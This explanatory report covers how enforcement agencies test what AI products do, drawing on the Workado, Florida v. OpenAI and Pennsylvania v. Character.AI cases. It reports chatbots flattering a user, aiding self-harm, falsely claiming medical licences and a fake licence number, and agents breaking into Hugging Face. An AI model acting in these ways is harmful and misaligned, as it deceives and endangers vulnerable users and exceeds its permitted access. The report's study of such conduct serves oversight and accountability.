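# How enforcement agencies can test what an AI product actually does

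## What an agency has to prove and how it can look

Companies make claims about their AI products, such as that a chatbot is safe for teenagers or that a program can recognise machine-written text. The law also forbids some conduct regardless of advertising, such as practising medicine without a licence. An agency that suspects a false claim or forbidden conduct has to show what the product actually does, and the maker's own description is not enough to prove this. In the United States, the work falls mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, and to state attorneys general and professional licensing boards. In other countries, data-protection authorities and AI regulators share it.

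Eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported accusations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and had harmful conversations with vulnerable users. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office accuses the company of deception about the product's safety. OpenAI's public statements are already on record, but an agency has to investigate how ChatGPT responds to a frightened patient or a fourteen-year-old.

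### The product a tester meets

A chatbot app consists of a language model, which computes text from text, and layers that the company adds around it. These include hidden instructions (the system prompt), which go in ahead of the customer's question; filters, which can block a question or an answer; a memory of what the user has said before; and tools such as web search. Software developers can also reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send questions and collect answers in bulk. When they use the API, developers supply the instructions, and many of the app's layers are absent.

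Most researchers test through the API because it is cheap, but the results can misrepresent how the app behaves. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the web apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, submitting each prompt five times. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but some differences were much larger. On a test of whether a model sides with the person describing a quarrel, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 per cent to 91.5) but lost to it in the app (90.8 to 93.9).

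The team then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. The average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the app and API ran the same copy of each model, so they showed a difference but could not determine its cause.

The difference between the API and the app does not always run in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 twenty-turn conversations, with a second program playing a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 showed more in the app. Newer models also differ by access route. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which included GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna in its comparison, found lower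 hostility scores on personality questionnaires through the API than in the app. If customers use the app, an agency should test the app and treat an API result as a lead.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model builds its answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen piece is added to the text and the process repeats. Suppose a user describes chest pain and the model, having produced "You should", gives "call" a probability of 90 per cent and "rest" 10 per cent. About one run in ten will continue with "rest", and the remainder of the answer will build on that word. Engineers call this kind of output stochastic. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but customers of a chat app usually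 have no access to it.

How much a product's answers vary between runs depends on what one measures. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the API three times each. When the model searched the web, two answers to the same question, both from ChatGPT or both from the API, shared only about 17 or 18 per cent of the pages they cited. The medical content varied less, and the conditions, tests and referrals mentioned in the answers overlapped by roughly 60 to 65 per cent. In the app tests by Wang and colleagues, two runs of the same item were both right or both wrong 94.8 per cent of the time.

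Changed context is another cause. The model processes earlier messages, stored memories and connected medical records along with the question, so two people who type the same words may be giving it quite different inputs. The company can also change the product overnight, without telling anyone, by swapping the model or editing its instructions. Kirgis and colleagues found such version drift when they tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour had completely reversed.

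Repeating a test deals with chance, because enough runs will show how likely a result is, but it does not account for context or drift. A thousand runs from a new account in April show only how the product behaved under those conditions at that time. An investigator who did not record the date, account type and settings may be unable to say later what the runs tested.

### One bad answer, or a rate of bad answers

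Whether a single screenshot is enough depends on the charge. One well-recorded instance can support an allegation of occurrence, the charge that a product does something at all. Pennsylvania's Department of State has brought such a case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. According to *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026), the law firm Troutman's survey of state enforcement, the complaint cites characters that claimed to be psychiatrists with Pennsylvania medical licences. If the law forbids that claim, later harmless conversations do not undo the violation.

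In an allegation of frequency, an agency claims that a product does something at a certain rate. Suppose a company advertises that its product correctly answers 95 of every 100 health questions. One wrong answer is consistent with that claim, and so are five in a row if the investigator looked for hard questions. The agency therefore needs a sample chosen by a rule it set beforehand, and the size of that sample limits what the agency can prove.

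Much of what an agency has to prove depends on the company's own wording. One counter-example disproves the claim that a product "never gives medical advice", but not the claim that it "rarely" does. A company will often reply that it could not reproduce the bad answer. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because an answer that appears in one run out of fifty will be missing from most sets of ten runs.

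### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and state attorneys general enforce broadly similar statutes. Under its Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) must find that something a company said, did or left out would probably mislead reasonable customers in that situation. It must also find that the point was material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do about the product. Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but the FTC (2025) still used the definition in an overview of its own powers.

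Under the 1983 statement, the agency need not find anyone who was actually deceived. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. The Commission presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. A pro forma disclaimer may not cure a misleading impression, so small print saying that a chatbot can make mistakes is no sure defence. Obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously is generally not treated as deceptive.

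An agency can challenge an objective claim by showing either that it is false or that the company had no adequate grounds for making it. The second route, the rule of substantiation, goes back to a case about a sunburn remedy that Pfizer had advertised as able to anaesthetise the nerves in burnt skin. The law firm Davis+Gilbert recounts that the FTC decided a company needs a "reasonable basis" before it makes such a claim. According to a law-review note, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, the FTC warned that an unsupported claim would break the law whether or not it was true.

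How much support is reasonable depends on six factors, which the FTC restated in its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation:

- the type of claim;
- the product;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of developing the evidence;
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests it advertises. The cost factor probably weighs against many AI companies, since running a few thousand prompts costs far less than running a clinical trial.

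The choice between these routes matters a good deal for a product that keeps changing. To prove a claim false, the agency has to establish how the product behaved, and if the product has changed, the company can argue that the agency tested a different version from the one it advertised. A substantiation case depends on the evidence the company had when it made the claim, so later updates do not affect it. The FTC wrote in 1984 that it may, at its discretion, consider later evidence when it decides whether to sue, how to judge the earlier evidence or how broad an order to seek, but later proof does not absolve a firm that had no basis for its claim at the time. In a falsity case, the date of the evidence does not affect whether a court may admit it.

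The substantiation requirement applies only when a company has made a claim. If it has made none, an agency must rely on omissions, a licensing law like Pennsylvania's, or the ban on unfair practices, which covers substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

### Four ways of looking

The simplest method is mystery shopping, or a test purchase, in which an investigator uses the product as an ordinary customer would, without saying who they are, and records what happens. The investigator needs an account and some patience, and tests the whole product, including its hidden instructions and filters. One session can prove that something happened, but not how often it happens or why, and it covers only the kind of customer the investigator pretended to be. Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT's special health mode for all 50 of their questions,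 but it switched on for only 42. The other eight were about somebody else's health, so an investigator posing as a patient's daughter would have tested a different product from one posing as the patient.

A new account also lacks a history. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A blank test account would probably not reveal that behavior. Investigators can deliberately introduce some differences between users with a matched-pair test, in which two invented customers or files differ in only one trait. Different treatment then points to that trait, though when a product's output varies randomly, a single pair can also differ by chance.

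Scripted probing means sending a fixed set of prompts, usually many times, and scoring the answers by a rule written in advance. It is the method for measuring how often a product behaves in a given way. Its weak points are the choice of prompts and the grader, the person or program that decides what counts as a failure. When Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants score the same chatbot replies, their ratings correlated at only 0.41 across the behaviours being scored. Running a script through an app is also slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours, and at that pace a thousand runs take about twenty hours. They also warn that companies' terms of service may restrict automated use of the app.

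A July 2025 probe by Missouri's attorney general shows how an agency can infer more than its test supports. His office relied on one question, which asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* reports that several ranked Donald Trump last and one refused. The office then wrote to four companies asking whether they had trained their chatbots to distort facts while advertising them as neutral. The chatbots' answers show what rankings the products gave but are hardly evidence of how anyone trained them. The letters, which asked for voluntary replies, sought documents about that training.

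An agency may also rely on tests published by academics, journalists or other outsiders. These cost it nothing, and the testers often have skills that it lacks. But the testers chose their questions for their own purposes, often tested through the API, and used a version that may no longer be available. Pu and colleagues finished their main round of testing on 22 April 2026, and OpenAI released its next family of models the following day.

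All of these methods examine the product from outside. A records demand is a legal order to hand over logs, documents or data. Logs are the company's stored record of what users entered and what the product returned. Only records can show what happened to real customers in the past, which version they were using, and what the company's staff already knew. If the company kept its logs, they can also show how often the product did something, even when no outside script could estimate it. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) list incomplete documentation and poor system logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

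### The powers behind a records demand

The FTC usually investigates suspected deception with a civil investigative demand, or CID, which can require documents, physical things, oral testimony, and written reports or answers to questions. Under the FTC Act, the agency's consumer-protection staff may use only CIDs, not subpoenas, to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, though news reports often call CIDs subpoenas. A recipient can petition the Commission to narrow or quash the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the Commission can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

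The FTC sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, an agency spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Marketing materials are relevant because, to prove deception, the agency must show what a company claimed as well as what it did. Less than two weeks later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

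Section 6(b) of the FTC Act gives the agency a broader tool, an order to file a written report, which it can use for a study even when it suspects no violation. In September 2025 the FTC announced such orders to seven chatbot companies, to learn how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. Under the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), each had 45 days to supply, among much else:

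- the model behind each product, with dates;
- an account of how system prompts, filters, memories and chat history shape the answers;
- the results of tests before and after launch;
- monthly counts of complaints about outputs;
- a representative sample of outputs on listed subjects, including the product's accuracy and characters presented as licensed professionals.

The first two items concern version drift and hidden context, which outside testers can only guess at. The company picks the sample for the last item, which limits its value as evidence. A notice in the order also excluded anything that federal communications-privacy law forbids a company to disclose, which is a real limit when the evidence is other people's conversations.

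States have their own versions. *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, June 2026) reported that a coalition was asking OpenAI for documents. As part of that effort, New York subpoenaed records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors, according to *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (HNGN, 2026).

None of these instruments gives an American agency the right to run tests inside a company's systems, as European law does for some regulators. The agency depends on what the company hands over, and the check on that is that a CID recipient must swear it has produced everything responsive. In guidance for businesses updated in August 2025, the FTC pointed to Amazon, which a court had sanctioned partly for wrongfully withholding documents requested by a CID. The evidence against Amazon included an inaccurate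 certificate of compliance that one of its lawyers had signed.

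## Workado and Florida's ChatGPT suit: relying on published tests

Workado, a company in Scottsdale, Arizona, sold the AI Content Detector, which coloured the sentences in a customer's text red, orange or green to show how likely it was that a machine had written them. In April 2025 the FTC announced a deception case against the company. The FTC's evidence of how well the detector worked came from results that the makers of the underlying model had posted online, and its complaint describes no test of the product by the agency itself.

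Florida's attorney general also relies on other people's tests in his 2026 suit against OpenAI, but those tests match his charges much less closely than the students' results matched the FTC's.

### What Workado claimed and what it had

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado claimed on its website until June 2024 that its detector could tell human from AI writing with 98 per cent accuracy, and in places 98.3 per cent. Workado also advertised that the detector could recognise writing from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that the company had trained it on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. An unlimited subscription cost $49 a month.

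Students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They put it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, under the name RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje, 2023) reports that the model was 98.2 per cent accurate on new abstracts and recognised 99.7 per cent of those written by ChatGPT. The FTC alleges that Workado based its 98.3 per cent accuracy claim solely on the academic results.

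The students had also tested the model on non-academic writing and published the results. In those tests, their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text was 74.5 per cent, and the model identified only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written pieces.

### Accuracy and detection rate

Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI, that a detector labels correctly. The detection rate, which engineers call recall, is the share of AI-written texts that it labels as AI. On an even mix of human and AI texts, a program that labelled everything as AI would have a detection rate of 100 per cent but an accuracy of 50 per cent.

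The FTC confused the detection rate with accuracy in its April press release. Citing its complaint, it wrote that independent testing had put "the accuracy rate on general-purpose content" at just 53 per cent. In the complaint, 53.2 per cent is the detection rate and the accuracy is 74.5 per cent.

Together, the two figures imply something that the FTC did not mention, which is how the detector treated human writing. Suppose the students used 2,000 texts, half of them AI-written:

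| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 532 | 468 | 1,000 |
| Human-written | 42 | 958 | 1,000 |

An accuracy of 74.5 per cent means 1,490 correct labels. Of these, 532 were for AI-written texts and 958 for human-written ones, so the detector passed about 96 per cent of the human writing and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent. In the press release, the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is roughly true of its ability to notice AI text, but wrong about the detector as a whole, because a coin would also flag about half of the human texts. The complaint makes a narrower and more accurate comparison, applying it to marketers who want to know whether a detector would spot their own AI-written copy.

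The calculation assumes that the test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, and that both percentages come from the same test of the same model. The FTC confirms neither assumption in the complaint, and its phrase "best result" suggests that the students had more than one accuracy figure.

Equal numbers of AI and human texts are at least plausible. For the research abstracts, Sivesind and Winje also reported that 96.8 per cent of the texts the model flagged were AI-written (its precision). That figure fits their accuracy and detection rate only if about half of the abstracts were AI-written. If AI texts made up 40 per cent of the non-academic test, the detector would have passed about 89 per cent of human writing. If they made up more than 55 per cent, the two published figures could not both come from that test, because the detector would have had to pass more human texts than there were.

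The rate of false flags matters because the FTC's complaint mentions students wrongly accused of cheating. If a teacher checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and the detector performed as it did on the test texts, it would flag about 53 of the AI-written essays and about 38 of the 900 human-written ones. Roughly four in ten accusations would then be false. A teacher could not work that out from a single accuracy figure, whether 98, 74.5 or 53 per cent.

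### Why the FTC did not need its own test

The students' results are imperfect evidence of how Workado's product behaved. Their non-academic texts were apparently introductions to Wikipedia articles, with the AI versions written by GPT-3, an older model than any that Workado's adverts named. The results therefore did not cover marketing copy, or text by Claude or Bard. The students also gave each text one of two labels, while Workado's customers saw sentences in three colours, so a tester would have had to decide whether orange counted as AI. The FTC was inferring the product's behaviour from the model's when it wrote that the product was probably accurate "around half the time" on AI-written non-academic text.

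Workado could have raised all of these points if the FTC had needed to prove the claim false. But the agency charged that the claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated" when Workado made it, so it could rely on the substantiation rule alone. Workado had claimed 98 per cent accuracy on the kinds of text its customers submit, but its only support was a test on research abstracts.

A new test by the agency would not have changed that, whatever the score. The students' poorer results did help the FTC, because they showed that accuracy depended heavily on the kind of text. It fell by nearly 24 points when the model was tested on writing other than research abstracts.

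The FTC also alleges that Workado had not tested the detector on ordinary writing. No outside tester could confirm this, because only the company could know for certain what tests it had run. The complaint does not explain how the agency found out, but the most likely source is Workado's own answers or files.

Workado settled, so no judge examined this evidence. The company did not formally admit wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*. The commissioners had found "reason to believe" that Workado broke the law, which is the standard for issuing a complaint and requires much less than proof. After receiving two public comments, the FTC approved the final order 3-0 in August 2025.

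The FTC's *Decision and Order* allows Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must have that evidence every time it makes a claim, and the evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" by the standards of the field. CyberScoop takes this to mean that Workado must test again every time it advertises. That seems to go further than the wording, since a test can stay timely for a while. But a test against 2023 chatbots would hardly support a claim about 2026 chatbots.

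Workado must also keep its evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more. Each violation could cost it up to $53,088. The FTC drafted the letter to customers, and its main sentence is, "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." The letter does not give the detector's error rate, which the FTC had never measured.

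### A government benchmark and no test at all

The FTC used published results in a similar way against IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software that settled in December 2024. The company had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". In its complaint, the agency drew on results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that runs the same sets of photographs through algorithms from many developers. In those tests, the error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms differed by gender and region of birth.

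These results fit the charge against IntelliVision better than the students' figures fit the one against Workado. A company that claims to be among the most accurate is comparing itself with competitors, and NIST had tested the competitors too. A claim of zero bias fails if there is any real difference between groups, so the FTC did not have to settle how much bias is too much. As with Workado, the evidence could still be disputed, because NIST tests the algorithms that companies submit, and these may differ from the version in a customer's door camera. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people while advertising millions of faces, which no test of the software's output could have established.

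The FTC did not need performance figures or examples of bad legal documents to bring its case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In its September 2024 complaint, the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check it. Those allegations were enough to bring the case because a company that compares its product with a lawyer needs some evidence for the comparison. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers, and the FTC made the order final in February 2025.

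All three companies settled, so the FTC never had to defend relying on other people's measurements, or on the lack of them, against a company's own expert.

### Florida's case against ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and Altman's description of a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also cites adverts in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and posts that encourage people to trust it with their healthcare.

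Workado had advertised a percentage, and the students had measured the same quantity on the same model. Most of OpenAI's statements are less specific. The most measurable one Florida quotes is OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's agent clearly outperforms people on realistic data-science tasks, and the state offers no test of it. Florida also alleges falsehood and failure to warn, but does not allege, as the FTC did in the alternative, that the company lacked support for its claims. Florida's case therefore depends much more on evidence of what ChatGPT does than the FTC's did on evidence of what Workado's product did.

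Florida first cites an international study by broadcasters, including the BBC and NPR, to support its charge that ChatGPT is "shockingly unreliable". Florida's attorney general says that around 45 per cent of questions about world events put to AI chatbots, "including ChatGPT", produce errors and misrepresent the news. That figure is an average over four products, so it does not establish the rate for any one of them. The average would be the same if all four chatbots failed 45 per cent of the time, or if one failed 90 per cent of the time and the other three failed 30 per cent.

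The products differed widely. The broadcasters found significant problems in 76 per cent of answers from Google's Gemini, more than double the share for any of the others, so ChatGPT's rate must have been below 38 per cent. Florida could have cited ChatGPT's own, lower result from the same study. The 45 per cent figure also includes poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, while major inaccuracies appeared in 20 per cent of answers.

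Even ChatGPT's own result would be incomplete evidence, because the broadcasters asked about the news, not about crops or medication. They published in October 2025, and by the time Florida sued, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The earlier error rate is some evidence about the newer models, but OpenAI can fairly ask whether it still holds.

Florida also cites 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that the *Washington Post* analysed in November 2025. The state quotes three alarming statements from them, including a claim that the Holocaust "wasn't about extermination". If the transcripts are genuine, they support an allegation that ChatGPT made these statements. They do not show how often ChatGPT produces falsehoods, because the state does not say how many of the 47,000 conversations contained one.

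A full count would not have solved the problem either, because the newspaper's sample was not random. It used chats that users had made public by creating share links, and people probably share strange or impressive conversations more often than dull ones. Florida also cites the newspaper's finding that ChatGPT tells users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", and the same doubt applies to it. To show that the product flatters people, the state would also need to know how often "yes" was the right answer.

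A study of chatbots and distressed teenagers has a different problem, because its percentages count chatbots and don't measure how often any one of them gives a particular answer. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, put the same bad ideas to ten bots. Florida cites him for the finding that chatbots "including ChatGPT" supported a teenager's plan to drop out of school 40 per cent of the time, and a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month 90 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent means that four of the ten bots supported dropping out, and ChatGPT could have been one of the other six.

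### The tests that fit, and the missing state test

Some of Florida's evidence concerns ChatGPT alone. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and asked it about drugs, dieting and self-harm. They reported that it typically gave a brief warning and then a detailed plan, and that it wrote suicide notes for a thirteen-year-old girl they had invented. This mystery shopping bears directly on the claim that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default. The group also repeated its questions on a larger scale and judged more than half of 1,200 answers dangerous. Florida's complaint omits that figure, although it is closer to a failure rate for ChatGPT than any other number available to the state. The figure is limited because the group chose the prompts and decided what counted as dangerous.

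A journalist at *Mother Jones* used a free account to simulate planning a mass shooting, and ChatGPT recommended a rifle. Florida also quotes a chatbot that agreed to a trip into the woods with a researcher posing as a girl who heard voices. The state does not name that chatbot, so the example is not evidence about OpenAI's product unless someone shows that the chatbot was ChatGPT.

Much of the remaining evidence consists of conversations between ChatGPT and people who later died or killed others, often taken from complaints in private lawsuits. If the logs are authentic, they are strong proof that these conversations took place. Florida also cites a rate from the logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT wrongly convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in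 86 per cent of their exchanges. That rate comes from one man's conversations and may not hold for other users.

OpenAI may find its own statements harder to answer than any of these tests. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it wrote that the model may produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". In April 2025 it acknowledged that a version of GPT-4o had leaned towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". These statements are about specific OpenAI models, and they bear on what the company knew.

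Florida does not describe any test of its own in its 83-page complaint. It writes that it "has investigated the matters alleged", and it pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the allegations but does not claim direct knowledge of them. Some would be easy to check. For example, the state alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, which an investigator could confirm by opening the website and recording the screen.

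The Florida attorney general's office may have tested ChatGPT even though its complaint doesn't describe a test. A complaint sets out allegations, and the evidence can come later, including logs that the court orders OpenAI to produce. In a separate criminal investigation, the office announced a subpoena for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Those documents could show how OpenAI meant its staff and product to respond to such users, but not how often ChatGPT responded that way.

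### Where the suit stands

So far the parties have mostly disputed which court should hear the case. By July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon in federal court, and Florida was asking to return it to state court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the federal court sent it back for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). That decision did not address the evidence about ChatGPT.

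On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction that would bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

The motion again relies on what others have found. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion quotes the chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate reacting to his group's test: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." The group had published that test more than a year earlier. Much of the newer material concerns OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, including their break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has disclosed several of these incidents, so the state may not need a test to prove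 them. But a break-in by an agent is poor evidence of how ChatGPT answers a fourteen-year-old.

OpenAI responded that it would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as the latest event in the case and its status as "under deliberation".

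## Pennsylvania v. Character.AI: an investigator poses as a patient

Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, depends almost entirely on a test by the state itself, whereas Florida's complaint describes none. An investigator from Pennsylvania's licensing agency, posing as a patient, chatted with one of the service's characters, and the character told him it was a doctor licensed in the state. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania asked its Commonwealth Court to stop the company from practising medicine without a licence.

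### The conversation with "Emilie"

Character.AI's users can create characters for other users to talk to. The creator decides who the character is, and the company's language model writes what the character says.

The fullest account of the test is in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The investigator opened a free account in Harrisburg with his state email address and set up a character to represent himself. He searched for "psychiatry", which returned many characters, and chose "Emilie". Its description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

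The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication could help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

The chatbot also claimed a medical education at Imperial College London, seven years of practice and full registration with Britain's General Medical Council. The investigator asked if it was licensed in Pennsylvania too. It answered, "I actually am licensed in PA", and mentioned a stint in Philadelphia. It gave a licence number, PS306189, which the department says is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

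That last check was unusually easy because the plaintiff is the board that issues the licences. An agency that tests a chatbot's medical advice may have to argue with the company's experts about what the right answer was.

The department leaves out several details that a court would probably want. It attaches no transcript and does not give the date of the conversation or say how many other characters the investigator tried. It also does not describe the character he made for himself, although that description may have been part of the text the model worked from. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that several characters had claimed to be licensed medical professionals, but that one claimed a Pennsylvania licence "in one instance". Troutman's survey overstates the evidence when it describes the complaint as citing several characters with Pennsylvania licences.

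Some of these gaps are easy to fill. A department investigator verified the complaint's facts, subject to penalties for false statements, and could testify about the conversation. The company should also be able to find the chat in its own logs, since the investigator used a state email address.

### What one conversation can prove

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to "hold forth as authorized to practice medicine and surgery". The state does not have to show that anyone was injured. The charge is therefore that the conduct occurred, and this one conversation can support it if the chat went as the department describes.

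The main legal question is whether the company "held forth" when its software wrote those words for a character that a user had invented, and more tests would not settle it. The department argues that the company practises medicine by "allowing" a character to present itself to the public as a licensed doctor.

This single conversation is weak evidence of how often the chatbot claims to hold a licence. A chatbot that does so in nine out of ten such conversations would probably have done so here, but one that does so in only one out of ten could have too. The department does not describe repeating the conversation, either with Emilie or with any other character.

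Pennsylvania alleges that Emilie had had about 45,500 "user interactions" by 17 April 2026, but doesn't define an interaction. The figure could mean 45,500 chats, or fewer than 2,300 if every message counts as an interaction and a typical chat has 20 messages. The number of people is probably lower than the number of chats, because some of them will have come back. The figure shows that Emilie was in regular use and that the investigator had not invented the character for his test, but not how many users lived in Pennsylvania, asked about a licence or received a false answer. The company could probably find out by searching Emilie's logs for the word "licensed".

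Frequency may still matter when the court decides what to order. Under the Act, a court that finds unlawful practice "shall enjoin" it. One conversation is good evidence for an order about Emilie, but the state wants the company to stop all its characters from posing as licensed professionals, and the department says there are over eighteen million of them. A judge asked to write an order that broad would reasonably want to know how many characters do this. The same question would come up if the state later accused the company of disobeying the order, because a character might still occasionally claim a licence even after the company had made an honest effort to prevent it.

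### Fictional characters and disclaimers

When the lawsuit was announced, the company declined to comment on it but defended its practices. Levy (2026), in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*, reported its statement that it posts disclaimers telling users that characters are not real people and that what they say "should be treated as fiction". The disclaimers also tell users not to rely on characters for professional advice. According to Dechert, a law firm, the company contends that these notices accompany every chat, and that a user who has been told a chat is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

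This argument has some merit. An actor who plays a surgeon is not practising medicine, and Emilie's description does give the user a role. But an actor does not offer to assess a member of the audience for depression. The investigator also asked about the world outside the story, and the chatbot answered with a real state and a licence number in a plausible format. Some users will believe a character's specific "yes" over a general notice that characters are fictional.

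The argument about reliance also fits this case badly. Reliance matters when a customer sues for damages over a loss caused by a false statement. The passages of the Medical Practice Act that the department quotes do not require anyone to have believed the false claim. The company can still argue that words nobody could take seriously are not "holding forth". The exact wording, size and position of the disclaimer would then matter. The department's complaint does not mention disclaimers, but a screen recording of the whole chat would show what the investigator saw.

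Some legislators want to take this defence away. According to Dechert, a bill that passed the New York Senate in May 2026 would stop chatbot operators from disclaiming liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. The bill would not apply to the Pennsylvania case.

The company also answers that users make the characters. A user presumably decided that Emilie was a psychiatrist, but is much less likely to have anticipated a question about Pennsylvania and supplied a licence number. The company could check by reading the instructions that Emilie's creator wrote. If they do not mention Pennsylvania, the model made up the licence.

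A test on another company's service suggests that a chatbot can claim to be licensed even when its creator has told it not to. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, built a therapist chatbot on Meta's platform and instructed it not to say that it was licensed. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that the chatbot said it was licensed in North Carolina anyway and gave a fake license number when asked. Character.AI uses a different model, so this result is only a reason to run the same experiment on Character.AI.

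Blaming the creators also doesn't explain why the character was still available. Emilie was public, and the investigator found it with a one-word search that any employee could have made.

### Did the investigator's questions lead the chatbot?

A company can object that an undercover tester's questions led the chatbot to its answers. Language models tend to give the answer a user seems to expect, and asking a character playing a doctor "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" encourages a yes.

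The objection applies to some parts of the conversation more than others. The description "Doctor of psychiatry" appeared before the investigator typed anything, and the chatbot brought up an assessment after he had described only his symptoms. But it was answering direct questions when it claimed that it could assess him for medication and that it was licensed in Pennsylvania. The department does not say what he asked before the chatbot listed its British credentials, or whether he asked for the licence number. The complaint mostly paraphrases his side of the conversation, which matters as much as the chatbot's.

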